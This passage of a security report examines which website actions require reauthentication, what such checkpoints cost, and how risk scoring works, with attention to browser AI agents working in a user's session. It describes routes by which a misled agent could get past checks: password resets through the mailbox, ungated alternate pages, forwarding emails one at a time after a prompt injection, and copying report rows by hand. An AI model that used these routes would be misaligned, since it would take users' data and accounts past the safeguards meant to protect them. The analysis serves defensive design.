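A site that follows all of these documents still has to decide which actions are sensitive. OWASP lists several account details as sensitive but leaves developers to identify highly sensitive operations. It argues that no single pattern of session management suits every application and tells developers to document a risk analysis. Bertocci and Campbell explain how a service can demand a better login but treat the reasons for demanding one as "out of scope".

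Two mail services could therefore both meet level 2 of the ASVS while treating an agent differently. Both would require full reauthentication before changing a phone number. One might also require it before exporting the whole mailbox, while the other lets any live session download it.

Most sites have no general duty to meet even the specific requirements. OWASP's standard is voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it, and RFC 9470 describes how to send a challenge but doesn't require any service to send one. European payment rules, by contrast, legally require banks and other payment companies to authenticate customers before many electronic payments.

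## Which actions sites protect

Researchers have created accounts on some sites, logged in and tried to change things to see which actions require reauthentication. They have looked mainly at access-changing actions, which affect who can get into an account later, such as setting a new password or adding a recovery address. Other actions can do harm without changing who can log in, such as when an agent sends a private file to the wrong client.

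Sites seem to protect actions that change account access more often than actions that cause harm directly, but there are many exceptions, and researchers have measured this for only a few of the actions that matter.

### Changing a password

Krause, Suray and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities*, tested how popular sites let users change their passwords. The team, from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, considered the top 402 sites in a popularity ranking and excluded 291, for example because they required a subscription or a passport. Between September 2024 and February 2025, the team created accounts on the remaining 111. Two researchers independently logged in to each site with a fresh browser profile, looked for the password settings and set a new password. They disagreed on 1.6% of their observations of this procedure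 and used screen recordings to settle the disagreements.

Fifteen sites sent users to the forgotten-password procedure instead of offering a password-change form. Of the other 96 sites, 80 asked for the current password, 11 verified the user's identity before showing the form, and 62 sent a notice after the change.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 11 sites were also among the 16 that didn't ask for the current password. Some overlap is likely, because a site that has just verified someone's identity has less reason to ask for the password again on the form. The number of sites that used neither check ranges from five, if all 11 were among the 16, to 16, if none were. So on between 5% and 17% of the sites with a form, an agent in a logged-in browser could have set a new password without passing either check.

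These figures come from new accounts with no optional second factor turned on. A site that asked the researchers for nothing might ask an established user for a code from an authenticator app. The researchers had also just logged in, so a site that counts a recent login as proof, as some sudo modes do, would have had no reason to prompt them. Less popular sites may do worse, though. Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, in *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, cite earlier research that found fewer and weaker security features outside the most popular services.

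Asking for the current password also protects less when an agent can open the user's mailbox. Almost all of the 111 sites let users reset a forgotten password, usually with a link or code sent by email. An agent that can't fill in the current password could log out, click "Forgot password" and get the link or code from the mailbox.

A user who gets a notice at least learns that something happened, but 34 of the 96 sites sent none. Bhattacharya and colleagues examined 100 popular services and found that 29 offered no logs or notifications that would help a user recognize someone else's access. Many logs identify visitors by device or location, which wouldn't distinguish an agent in the user's own browser from the user.

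Changing a password may also fail to shut an agent out. Krause and colleagues found that only 8 of the 96 sites said a password change would end every session, and another 12 said it would end some sessions but keep the current one. If an agent has its own session in a remote browser, the user may have to end that session separately.

### Changing two-factor settings

Checks on two-factor settings were less common in an earlier test. *A Systematic Study of the Consistency of Two-Factor Authentication User Journeys* (2022) covers 85 popular sites that offer two-factor login. The researchers set it up on each site and recorded whether the site verified the user's identity before allowing changes to the two-factor settings.

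They report how consistent the sites were as an entropy, a measure of how evenly a group is divided. If *p* is the share of sites that verify identity, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when all sites do the same thing and 1 when exactly half of them verify identity. The researchers report an entropy of 0.99 and say that most sites verify identity. With 85 sites, that means 47 or 48 verify identity. The other 37 or 38 let anyone using the session change how the account's second factor worked.

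When the researchers grouped the 85 sites by similarity, they found a group of 30 that almost entirely omitted both the identity check and the notice afterwards. On such a site, a misled agent could register an attacker's phone as a second factor, and the user might not learn of it until the next login. The researchers also found a group of sites that almost always verified identity before someone switched off a two-factor option.

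About 56% of the sites in this study checked the user's identity before changes to two-factor settings, while 83% of sites in the CISPA study asked for the current password. The samples and years differ, so the gap may not be real. Under OWASP's current standard, the settings in both studies would require full reauthentication at level 2, but a substantial minority of popular sites didn't protect them at all.

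### Changing an email address

The most useful figures on email addresses come from *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou* (Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues, 2018), a study of single sign-on, which lets people log in to one site with their account at another. The researchers chose 29 popular websites that accepted Facebook logins and created an account on each through Facebook. They then copied the Facebook session cookie to a clean browser, logged in to the sites from there, and tried to take lasting control of the accounts. Like many browser agents, they had a live session but didn't use a password.

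Of the 29 sites, 15 allowed changes to the account's email address without a password, and seven required one. Five didn't let users change the address, in some cases because it came from Facebook. The remaining two didn't support passwords.

On the 15 open sites, the new address was enough to take over the account. Six let the researchers set a password without entering the old one, and the other nine sent a password-reset link to the new address. Four sites in the study made these changes without any authentication and didn't notify the account's owner.

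This is partly because many of these accounts had no password. Of the 27 sites that supported passwords, 25 made them optional for people who logged in through Facebook. When an account has no password, as with GitHub's managed accounts, the site has nothing of its own to check, but it can ask Facebook to authenticate the user again. In a wider test of 95 websites and phone apps, only two consistently requested this reauthentication at login.

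The sites may have changed since 2018, and users who signed up with a password may have had better protection even then. A brief search turned up no newer count of sites that require reauthentication before users change their email, turn off two-factor login, export data or delete their account, though such counts may exist.

### Routes around a checkpoint

Even when a site gates an action, the same result may be available elsewhere on the site. Ghasemisharif and colleagues found several examples:

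- A news site asked for the user's Facebook password before it opened the account settings. But it let anyone in the session create a password for the news account without a check, and the new password then opened the settings.
- An app required a fresh Facebook login from returning users. If someone chose to create an account instead, the app recognized the existing session and logged them in to the old account.
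- A large identity provider let someone add a phone number without entering the password, then accepted that number as a way to reset the password.

In each case, the developers had protected one route and overlooked another. A later paper by Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis, *Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management Flaws*, traces such flaws to the complexity of running a site's own accounts alongside single sign-on, rather than to the login protocols themselves.

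An agent that isn't attacking the site may still find one of these routes. If a page asks for a password the agent doesn't have, the agent may look for another page that completes the task. The counts above are of sites that show a prompt on one particular form, so they give an upper limit on how many sites prevent the change.

### What large services list

Companies' help pages show which actions they consider sensitive, but not how reliably the identity checks appear. According to Google's *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action*, users must verify their identity before changing their password, turning on two-step verification, viewing saved passwords or saved account activity, or downloading their data.

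For changes inside particular products, Google says only that it "may ask". Its examples include transferring ownership of a YouTube channel, changing an advertising account's budget, and buying something from Google. In Gmail, they include creating or changing sensitive filters, adding a forwarding address, and enabling IMAP, which lets other mail programs read the mailbox. Berkeley Lab's guidance on these checks also lists adding a Gmail delegate, which gives another person access to the mailbox.

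To pass the check, the user needs a device or security key that has been registered to the account for at least seven days, so someone who has just added their own key to a stolen account can't use it straight away. If the user can't pass, Google may block the action for seven days, after which the action no longer needs verification. The delay gives the account's owner time to notice. But an agent that runs the same task every week could fail the first time and succeed on a later run without the owner's help.

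The table compares the actions on Google's list with those covered by GitHub's sudo mode and by a check that Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, introduced in 2026.

| Action | Google | GitHub | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing credentials | Password, two-step verification | Email address, SSH keys, access tokens | Not established |
| Exporting data | Downloading account data | Not listed | Exporting or printing reports |
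| Sending messages | Not listed | Not listed | Not established |
| Buying with a stored card | Sometimes, for purchases from Google | Not listed | Not established |
| Deleting content | Not listed | Not listed, apart from webhooks | Not established |
| Closing the account | Not listed | Deleting the account | Not established |

An action marked "Not listed" may still be protected, because neither Google nor GitHub claims to list every check. Salesforce's notices cover only reports, so they don't show whether it protects the actions in the other rows. The table leaves out Amazon, Facebook, banks and other webmail providers because their help pages were not checked. These companies may well protect some of the same actions.

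### Salesforce's check on report exports

A Salesforce report can list thousands of a company's customers with their contact details and orders, so a single export can be valuable to a thief. Salesforce's *Balancing Security and Agility* gives session hijacking as the reason for the new check. It says that even an attacker with a valid session identifier shouldn't be able to extract the most sensitive data.

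Salesforce originally planned to require step-up authentication for viewing reports as well as exporting them. It tried this first in sandboxes, the copies of a system that customers use for testing. Some dashboards displayed an error because they appeared in a part of the page that couldn't show a prompt. When an administrator logged in as another employee to fix a problem, the prompt went to the employee. Salesforce fixed these faults and narrowed the check, which now applies only to exporting or printing a report.

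Salesforce's *Important Update* scheduled enforcement of the check on live systems for July 1 to July 25, 2026. Nintex, whose software uses Salesforce reports, confirms in its *Step up authentication for reports advisory* that enforcement began on July 1.

The check opens a time window, much as sudo mode does. *Step up Auth for exporting reports*, a guide for users of the personnel software Sage People, says administrators can set the window to between 1 and 120 minutes from the last successful step-up. With the default of 120, if a sales manager enters a code at 9:10 to export one report, an agent in the same session can export others until 11:10. At Box, a file-storage service, an administrator who passes a second-factor check can perform other critical actions for 15 minutes without another prompt, according to the company's *Multi factor authentication required for admin console critical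 actions*.

Salesforce does not apply the check to its mobile app, scheduled background jobs, or users of Experience Cloud, its product for giving customers and partners access. *Step up Auth for exporting reports* also lists API access as unaffected, so a program with its own credentials can keep fetching data.

If a company limits the network addresses from which an employee may log in, Salesforce also skips the check when the employee's address hasn't changed since login or when the company enforces those limits on every request. This exemption is reasonable if the threat is a thief who has copied a cookie to a computer elsewhere. But an agent in the employee's own browser normally uses the employee's address, so the exemption removes the one prompt that might have stopped it.

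Even where a site requires reauthentication before an export, an agent can still open the report on the screen, read the rows and copy them into an email. Copying 50 customers this way is hardly slower than exporting them, but copying 50,000 would take a long time and might give the user a chance to notice. The check therefore probably limits how much data an agent can take in one task.

### Comparing access and harm

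Like most of GitHub's checks, Gmail's protect actions that change access. A forwarding address or a delegate gives somebody ongoing access to the mail, and a filter can hide a security warning from the owner. Google's list of protected actions doesn't include sending a message.

The difference matters for the kind of prompt injection described earlier, in which a hidden instruction told an agent to forward a user's emails. If the agent tries to add the attacker's address as a forwarding address, Google may ask for proof of identity. If the agent instead forwards existing emails one at a time, it only sends messages. The attacker doesn't receive future mail that way, but the existing emails may contain what they wanted.

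Several checks cover actions that don't let anyone new into the account. Google protects money by asking for verification before a purchase or an increase in an advertising budget. GitHub's check before account deletion protects against losing the account. In the 2018 study, a travel site asked for the Facebook password before it showed payment information.

Exports are harder to classify. Downloading a mailbox or a customer list gives nobody a new way to log in, but whoever has the file keeps it after the session ends, much as they would keep an access token. Google and Salesforce both protect exports. This fits the pattern quite well if exports count as changing access, but if they count as harmful in themselves, two large companies are protecting harmful actions.

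Conversely, many sites leave actions that change account access unprotected. In the studies above, 15 of 29 sites did not protect changes to the email address, and 37 or 38 of 85 did not protect changes to two-factor settings.

The researchers didn't count how many sites ask for proof before a user sends a message, buys something or deletes a file, so the counts alone aren't enough to conclude that sites protect harmful actions less often. The best evidence for this comes from Ghasemisharif and colleagues, who found that a stolen session gave them the same access as the account's owner on most of the 95 sites and apps. Depending on the service, they could read and send private messages or view past orders, and in one case they tipped a driver after the owner's trip. They chose these actions to show what an attacker could do, so their results don't give a rate for each action. But the results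 suggest that an agent in an ordinary session can often do serious harm without reaching any checkpoint the other studies counted.

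## Why most actions have no checkpoint

Some honest users give up at every checkpoint because they have forgotten the password, can't find their phone or decide that the task isn't worth the trouble. A site therefore has to weigh the harm a prompt prevents against the business it drives away. For actions that customers take often and thieves rarely attempt, the prompt can easily do more harm than it prevents.

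### Comparing savings with costs

Take one kind of action on one site. Let *q* be the share of requests that are illegitimate, meaning that the account holder didn't want them, *s* the share of those that a checkpoint would stop, and *L* the average loss from each. Let *a* be the share of honest users who give up at the checkpoint, and *m* what each honest request is worth to the site. The checkpoint saves *q* × *s* × *L* per request on average and costs about *a* × *m*, so it pays when

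*q* · *s* · *L* > *a* · *m*.

The table applies this to two actions at an online shop. All the inputs are invented.

| | Purchase with a stored card | Change of email address |
|---|---|---|
| *q*, illegitimate share | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| *s*, share stopped | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *L*, loss from each | $200 | $300 |
| *a*, honest users who give up | 1% | 2% |
| *m*, value of an honest request | $5 | $1 |
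| Saving per request | $0.0016 | $0.48 |
| Cost per request | $0.05 | $0.02 |

Checking purchases costs the shop about 31 times what it saves, while checking email changes saves 24 times what it costs. Most of the difference comes from *q*. Customers buy things far more often than they change their email address. But a thief who wants to keep an account has a good reason to change the address, so thieves probably make a larger share of those requests.

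The purchase checkpoint breaks even when *q* = (*a* × *m*) / (*s* × *L*) = 0.05 / 160, or about 1 in 3,200. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the checkpoint, the support for people who can't pass it, and the time other people spend passing it.

Agents could raise *q* above that point, because a purchase by a misled or mistaken agent is illegitimate even if nobody stole the account. Suppose agents make a tenth of the shop's purchases and get one in 300 of them wrong. Then *q* rises to about 1 in 2,900, and the checkpoint becomes worthwhile if nothing else changes.

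But *s* would probably change too, because a password prompt stops a stranger who doesn't know the password but not an agent that can fill in the password from the browser. If the prompt stopped only a tenth of illegitimate purchases, the break-even *q* would be 1 in 400.

The shop could instead use a prompt that no agent can answer. This would stop more unwanted purchases, but it would also stop honest ones whenever the user isn't there to respond. If the shop lost every honest purchase by an agent, *a* would rise to almost 11% and the break-even *q* to about 1 in 290.

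### How many people give up

Most published figures on abandonment come from card payments. European payment rules require strong customer authentication, which combines two of three things: something the customer knows, has or is. In an online shop, this is often a challenge, in which the bank that issued the card asks the buyer for a code or an approval in its app.

Early results were poor. In the first half of 2021, about 22% of browser payments and 53% of in-app payments failed at this step, according to one card network's data cited by the trade association EMA (2022). The Paypers' *SCA for PSD2 could cost merchants more than EUR 100 bln* describes industry tests in which buyers abandoned 25% of payments under the new challenge protocol, compared with single-digit percentages without it.

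Microsoft had been sending a small random sample of its own sales through the new system since September 2019. Random selection helps because banks normally challenge the payments they find suspicious, which may be more likely to fail anyway. In *Microsoft SCA Testing Results*, Jordaan calls the success rates for challenges "low to very low" and says customers abandoned checkout at high rates. He was arguing for a delay in enforcing the rules, so Microsoft had an interest in the result.

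Authentication challenges still often fail. Arcot (2026), a vendor of authentication systems, reports that buyers completed 79.5% of challenges on its network in February 2026. More than half of the failures were timeouts, or about 11% of all challenges.

Fraud probably explains few of these failures. Arcot counted roughly 8 million confirmed frauds among 2.8 billion transactions in 2025, and banks challenged about 40% of transactions. Even if banks had challenged every confirmed fraudulent transaction, these would have made up less than 1% of challenges, although some failed attempts may have been unconfirmed fraud.

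A failed challenge isn't always a lost sale, because the buyer may try again, pay another way or go to a physical shop. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023) cites an estimate of up to €33.5 billion in failed transactions from the introduction of strong authentication, but says that only a small fraction of this is a real cost. It values the reduction in fraud at about €0.9 billion a year. If merchants really lost about 2.7% of the €33.5 billion, one year's reduction in fraud would cover the loss, not counting the roughly €5 billion cost of building the system.

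The prompt's design also affects how many people finish. In a three-month experiment by the payment company Stripe, some buyers confirmed card payments with a fingerprint instead of a one-time code. According to W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation, Stripe Experiment, and Next Steps*, completed payments rose by 8% and authentication took less than a third of the time.

Batra and Blujdea of Stripe, which also sells payment services, argue in *The conversion paradox* that the quality of prompts matters more than their number. They report that French banks challenge buyers about twice as often as banks elsewhere in the European Economic Area, yet buyers in France complete their purchases at high rates. They attribute this partly to habit, since French cardholders adopted chip-and-PIN cards early. A site that introduces an unfamiliar prompt may not do as well.

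### Reauthentication every 90 days

Figures from British finance apps are closer to reauthentication on an ordinary site. These apps show a customer's accounts at several banks in one place, and rules once required customers to reauthenticate with each bank every 90 days. Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3-month re-authentication requirement* reports a trade association's figure, cited by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), that apps lost around 20–40% of customers at reauthentication.

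One provider's own analysis, in Open Banking's *90 days impact*, found that it lost about 13% of its active customers to reauthentication every 90 days. *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90-day reauthentication*, an industry opinion piece in The Paypers, reports that 32.7% of users at another provider didn't reauthenticate. More than half of them later logged in to the app again, so many hadn't meant to leave. In November 2021, the FCA changed the rule so that customers could confirm their consent with the app, without going back to the bank.

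These customers faced a prompt because 90 days had passed. Someone who has just decided to change an email address has more reason to finish, so fewer people may give up. A brief search found no comparable figures for password prompts on ordinary sites.

### Real fraud rates

The European Banking Authority (EBA) collected fraud rates while banks were introducing strong authentication. Its *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021) shows that the average share of online card payments that issuers reported as fraudulent fell from 0.12% in December 2020 to 0.06% in April 2021. The EBA says the spread of strong authentication "coincided with and may have resulted in" less fraud, but warns that the figures may not include fraud that banks discovered later.

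Even the lower rate, about 1 in 1,700, is well above the break-even point of 1 in 3,200 for the invented purchase. But real abandonment also seems well above the invented 1%. If challenges permanently lost 10% of honest purchases, the break-even *q* would be 1 in 320, and challenging every payment wouldn't be worthwhile. This helps explain why banks use risk scores to choose which payments to challenge.

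The fraud rate for purchases within a logged-in session may be even lower, because a thief who has only a card number can use it at a shop where the victim has no account.

### Herley's case against user effort

The comparison so far ignores the time people spend passing the checkpoint. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that it is rational for users to reject most security advice because everyone who follows it has to make an effort, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. If an attack does harm *H* to each victim and the advice lowers a user's chance of becoming one by Δ*p*, the advice is worth following only if the burden of doing so is less than Δ*p* × *H*.

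Herley's main example is the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing, in which a fake site collects passwords. He estimates that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year and that each victim spends ten hours sorting it out, which averages 2.2 minutes a year across all users. Reading addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Herley also found that banks refunded almost all the money victims lost.

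The same argument works against frequent checkpoints. Herley values an hour of a user's time at $14.50, twice the US minimum wage at the time. At that rate, a ten-second prompt costs the user about four cents, or 25 times what the invented purchase checkpoint saves. The email checkpoint saves 48 cents, so it still passes his test. Herley also says that not all security advice is counterproductive and that its cost should be proportional to the number of victims.

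One reply to Herley is that some checkpoints have better evidence behind them than the advice he criticized. He knew of no evidence that a browser's certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm, but the European Commission reports that the fraud rate for remote card payments was 70–80% lower with strong authentication than without it.

This is only a correlation, and for remote credit transfers the fraud rate was higher with strong authentication. The Commission suggests this may be because low-risk transfers are exempt. The card figures could be misleading too, since many of the payments without strong authentication involved parties outside Europe, where fraud was more common.

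Herley's method also measures harm while existing defences are in place. Few people may lose their accounts through email changes partly because many sites ask for a password first. If a site removed the prompt because losses were low, losses could rise.

### The Wikimedia debate

Developers of MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, have argued about annoyance and security for about eight years on the Wikimedia Phabricator task page *All security-sensitive MediaWiki functionality should require elevated security*. An early participant, Bawolff, warned that too many prompts would annoy users. He also worried that people who got used to typing their password would be more likely to type it into a fake prompt, in which case a checkpoint could cause some of the thefts it was meant to prevent.

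Others answered that Wikimedia should ask for the second factor instead of the password. A stolen one-time code is less useful because it soon expires, and a passkey doesn't work on a fake site at another address.

Another participant estimated that requiring two-factor login for the more than 5,000 users with administrator rights or higher would take at least five full-time staff to help people who couldn't log in. A developer replied that the proposal was only about reauthentication, which could be an ordinary password check.

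The debate resumed in 2026 after an incident involving a script and a staff account. Many Wikipedia editors use scripts that run in their browser and act through their session, much as an agent does. One participant argued that a password prompt would have prevented the incident, because these scripts don't run on the login page. Another pointed out that a malicious script could show a fake login form on Wikipedia itself, where a password manager would fill in the password.

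RoySmith thought the complaint about annoyance was outdated, since reauthenticating on many computers now takes only a tap on a fingerprint reader. He suggested buying a keyboard with a reader, at about $150, for anyone with advanced permissions who lacked one. Another participant objected that such permissions had nothing to do with owning the hardware, and mentioned a skilled Russian Wikipedia contributor who lives on $160 a month. Others noted that software on an ordinary computer can do the same job, though less securely.

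Participants also asked whether the check would block bots, the programs that do routine editing, or whether people could avoid it by using the bots' programming interface. The answer was that bots with their own passwords would probably be exempt, because malicious page scripts don't normally affect them. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI agents, because text on a page can mislead them.

Wikimedia plans to require some form of reauthentication for some sensitive actions and will probably start with staff accounts that have powerful rights.

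### Who bears the loss

In the invented example, *L* is the whole loss from an illegitimate request, but a site has a financial reason to count only its own part. If someone takes over an account by changing its email address, the owner may lose years of messages while the site pays only for support. Herley cites an estimate of $10 for a password reset with a support worker's help. If the shop bears only $10 of the $300 loss, its email checkpoint saves it $0.016 per request and costs $0.02. The shop would then save money by leaving the checkpoint out, even though it is still clearly worthwhile for the shop and its customers together.

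In European card payments, the losses and benefits of stronger authentication also fall on different groups. The European Commission lists failed sales as a loss to merchants and lower fraud as a benefit to consumers, which may be one reason strong authentication became common only after a law required it. Banks have more reason to act without such a law when they have to refund customers. In the United States, Herley explains, federal rules limit a customer's liability for many unauthorized transfers to $50 if the customer reports the loss within two days.

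### Accounts and features that don't fit

A password prompt also doesn't work for the many single sign-on users who have no password on the site. If the site sends them back to their identity provider to log in again, they have to leave the page in the middle of a task. W3C describes the same difficulty with card payments, where shoppers tend to dislike going to their bank's website and merchants dislike sending them there. Developers would also have to build and maintain this redirect alongside the password prompt.

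Existing features can also cause problems for a checkpoint. Until Salesforce fixed the faults in its check on reports, customers' only workarounds were to disable dashboards or pause scheduled reports.

### Undo, delay and notices

A site can often reduce the harm with less burden by letting the action go ahead and making it reversible. Undo adds almost no work for honest users, because they use it only when something has gone wrong. Wikipedia relies on it for ordinary editing. Almost anyone can change most articles, and other editors can restore the earlier version.

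If users notice and reverse a share *u* of illegitimate requests, a checkpoint saves only *q* × *s* × *L* × (1 − *u*). Suppose customers can cancel an order before it ships, and they catch half of the unwanted ones. The purchase checkpoint saves $0.0008 instead of $0.0016. For an email change, the shop could send a notice to the old address with a link that reverses the change. Even if nine out of ten victims used the link in time, the checkpoint would save $0.048, more than twice its cost.

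A delay gives people more time to notice an unwanted action. A site could wait a week before deleting an account, for example, since few honest users need immediate deletion. It couldn't hold every message for a week, so delays for common actions have to be short.

These substitutes work less well with agents because they depend on the user noticing the problem. A user who has handed over a task may not look at the account for hours and may trust the agent's summary of what it did. An emailed notice may not reach the user if the agent can open the mailbox.

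Undo also can't retrieve information that has left the site. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the user can delete the message from the sent folder, but the stranger still has the list.

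## Risk scores that decide whether to ask

A site can also make a checkpoint less burdensome by showing it only when a request looks suspicious. In risk-based authentication, the site computes a score from circumstances such as the network address, browser, device and time of day. *Improving Password Security*, an online overview of the method, describes how the site lets the user in when the score is low, asks for something more, such as confirmation of an email address, when it is medium, and refuses when it is high.

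In the invented shop from the last section, one purchase in 100,000 was illegitimate, and a checkpoint was worthwhile only if at least about one in 3,200 was. Suppose a risk score selects 1% of the purchases, and these include 80% of the illegitimate ones. About one in 1,250 of the selected purchases is then illegitimate, so prompting those customers is worthwhile even though prompting everyone isn't.

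Using a risk score to decide whether to ask for reauthentication only works if illegitimate requests look different from legitimate ones. Requests from a thief in another country usually do, but requests from an agent in the user's own browser may not.

### A score from two features

Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested a formula of a kind that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn probably used in some form. For each feature of a login, it divides how common the value is among all users by how common it is in this user's own history. With two features, the score for user *u* is

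*S* = (*p*(*x*₁) / *p*(*x*₁ | *u*)) × (*p*(*x*₂) / *p*(*x*₂ | *u*)) × (*p*(*u* | attack) / *p*(*u* | legit)).

Here *x*₁ might be the network and *x*₂ the browser. *p*(*x*₁) is the share of all logins on the site that come from that network, and *p*(*x*₁ | *u*) is the share of this user's legitimate logins that come from it. The last fraction compares how likely attackers are to target the account with how often its owner logs in. A site with no data on attacks can treat all users as equally likely targets, which makes the fraction 1 for anyone who logs in as often as the average user.

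On a hypothetical site, a user has ten past logins, which is average. Eight came through her home internet provider, which carries 20% of the site's logins, and all ten came from the same browser version, which accounts for 40%. The formula would divide by zero for a value she has never used, so the site has to assign that value a small frequency. In this example, the site uses a tenth of the value's frequency among all users, which makes the ratio 10.

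| Login | Network ratio | Browser ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home provider, usual browser | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.4 / 1 = 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Hotel network, usual browser | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| New network, new browser | 10 | 10 | 100 |

If the site asks for further proof at any score above 1, the user gets a prompt at the hotel. If it raises the threshold to 5, she gets no prompt, but a thief who uses the same browser version also gets in from a new network.

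A match on a rare value lowers the score more than a match on a common one. If only 1% of logins came from her browser version, the browser ratio would be 0.01 instead of 0.4. This makes sense if the thief doesn't know which browser she uses, because matching a rare one by accident is unlikely.

Wiefling and colleagues split each feature into parts and weighted them. They gave the full network address a weight of 0.6, the provider's network 0.3 and the country 0.1. They divided the user agent string, a line of text giving the browser version and operating system, in a similar way. They also recorded the time of each login, but their main tests used only the network address and the user agent string.

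### How often honest users get a prompt

The data came from Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company whose customers log in to use services such as cloud storage and billing. It covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts between February 2020 and February 2021. Wiefling and colleagues set the threshold to block a chosen share of simulated attacks, then replayed the legitimate logins to see how often the site would have asked for more proof.

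All the simulated attackers already had the password. Some connected from random places around the world. Others appeared to be in the victim's country, and the more careful ones also chose a location and browser the victim was likely to use. The table gives the median number of logins per prompt for users with a history of 12 logins.

| Share of attacks blocked | Random location | Victim's country | Victim's likely location and browser |
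|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | No prompts | 12 | 12 |

How often risk-based authentication asks for more proof depends on the user, although Wiefling and colleagues conclude that it rarely does so in practice. The average Telenor customer logged in only 3.8 times, and with a history of four logins, blocking 99% of the careful attackers meant a prompt at every second login. At the same setting, daily users got a prompt at about every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less often got one almost every time. Browsers update and network addresses change, so an infrequent visitor is more likely to return with new values.

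An earlier study, *What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021), applied the same formula to 9,555 logins by 780 users of a learning site for medical students. Blocking 99% of the careful attackers there required a prompt at one in 12 logins, compared with one in four at Telenor for users with the same number of past logins.

The method is well suited to the attacks Telenor mostly faced. About 97% of the attacks Wiefling and colleagues identified came from outside the victim's country, so even a lenient threshold would have stopped most of them.

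They also replayed 87 real account takeovers that Telenor's security team had confirmed. A threshold that caught 68 of them would have prompted honest users at about every sixth login. Catching 72 would have required prompts at more than half of all logins. The score used only the network address and the user agent string, so the takeovers it caught must have had an unusual value for at least one of them. An agent in the user's own browser can have the usual values for both.

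### How many sites score logins

The largest recent count is from Gavazzi, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Multi-Factor and Risk-Based Authentication Availability*. They created accounts on 208 popular sites and logged in to most of them ten times from a Linux computer in Boston. They then tried to log in with the right password from an IP address in Bulgaria, using a different browser, operating system and screen size. Two months later they tried again from New Zealand, with all three changed again.

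On the second attempt, 46 sites (22%) blocked the login or asked for more proof. Another 23 let it through but sent the user an alert, and 139 did nothing visible. The most popular sites did better, with about half of those tested in the top 50 blocking the attempt. The count of 46 is a lower limit, because some sites may protect only older or more active accounts.

Twenty-four of the 46 sites emailed a code, four emailed a link, and two offered a code by email or text message. A browser agent with access to the user's mailbox could therefore pass the check on up to 30 of the sites.

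No newer study gives a comparable count. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) covers only Google, Amazon and Facebook, where several test cases rarely triggered a check. In *Who is Trying to Access My Account?* (2025), Wei, Wang and colleagues tried 251 popular sites and collected 161 emails about account access. Some of those emails followed wrong passwords or reset requests, so the total doesn't show how many sites score a login that uses the right password.

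Wei and colleagues also surveyed 258 people in the United States about such emails, and 46% suspected that the emails might be phishing. Agents could make the emails harder to interpret. A user whose agent signs in from a remote browser may get a warning about an unknown computer in a distant data centre, and a thief's login could produce much the same warning.

### Scores after login

All of these counts concern logins, but an agent that starts work in a live session doesn't log in. To catch it, the site would have to compute a new score when the agent tries to do something sensitive.

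Gavazzi and colleagues looked for such checks on 50 sites that hadn't blocked the suspicious login. All 50 let them view the account settings, and 48 let them change personal information such as the home address. Ten required email verification before a password change, but they also required it on the usual computer, so the password change itself triggered the check. The researchers found no sign that any of the 50 sites used a risk score after login.

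For the 46 sites that had blocked the suspicious login, the researchers copied the cookies from a logged-in browser to the suspicious computer. Ten sites rejected the copied session. Rejecting copied sessions hinders a thief who has stolen cookies, but not an agent in the user's own browser.

Some large services probably do more. Google says it "may ask" for verification before certain changes, which suggests that the decision depends on more than the action itself. But outsiders can't easily tell which other factors matter, or how much.

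### The same score for an agent

Suppose the site in the worked example computes a score before each sensitive action, using the same two features. An agent in the user's own browser sends its requests through her home provider and from her usual browser version, so it scores 0.1, the same as she does. An agent that controls her whole desktop and opens the same browser also scores 0.1. Working at three in the morning could reveal either agent, but only if the site also used time of day as a feature and the user normally slept at that hour.

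More detailed information about the browser doesn't help much. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded 418 browser features, including screen size, fonts and the number of processor cores, for seven browser agents. On the same Mac, OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude extension and the open-source agent Browser Use had identical values, because the values mostly reflected the computer. Skyvern, another open-source agent, changed some values, reporting a New York time zone on a computer set to Los Angeles.

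At first, both of a remote browser's values are new to the user's history, so its score is 100 and the site asks for more proof or refuses the login. Its other features may also be unusual. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's remote agent consistently reported 13 processor cores and a single installed font. The Manus agent's remote browser mostly ran on Linux with its clock set to UTC.

But the user will usually want her own agent to get in, so she types the code and the site adds the login to her history. Suppose 1% of the site's logins come from the remote browser's network and 2% use its browser version. One of her 11 logins now has this network and browser version, so the network ratio is 0.01 / (1/11) = 0.11 and the browser ratio is 0.22. Because she has logged in slightly more often than average, the last fraction is about 0.91, and the score is 0.022. Her own browser now scores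 0.11.

After a single approved login, the remote browser therefore gets a risk score one-fifth that of the user's own computer, because its values are rarer. A thief with her password who used the same remote browser service would get the same low score. Real systems might avoid this by giving weight to the full network address, which may differ between sessions, or by waiting for several logins before trusting a new device.

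### Mouse movements and typing

A site can also measure how someone uses the page, because browsers report key presses, clicks, scrolling and mouse movements to the page's scripts. Current agents produce these events quite differently from people.

Wang and colleagues built a test website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum post. Seven agents made about 1,000 visits each, and 56 students made 546 in total. The students moved the mouse continuously between clicks, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target.

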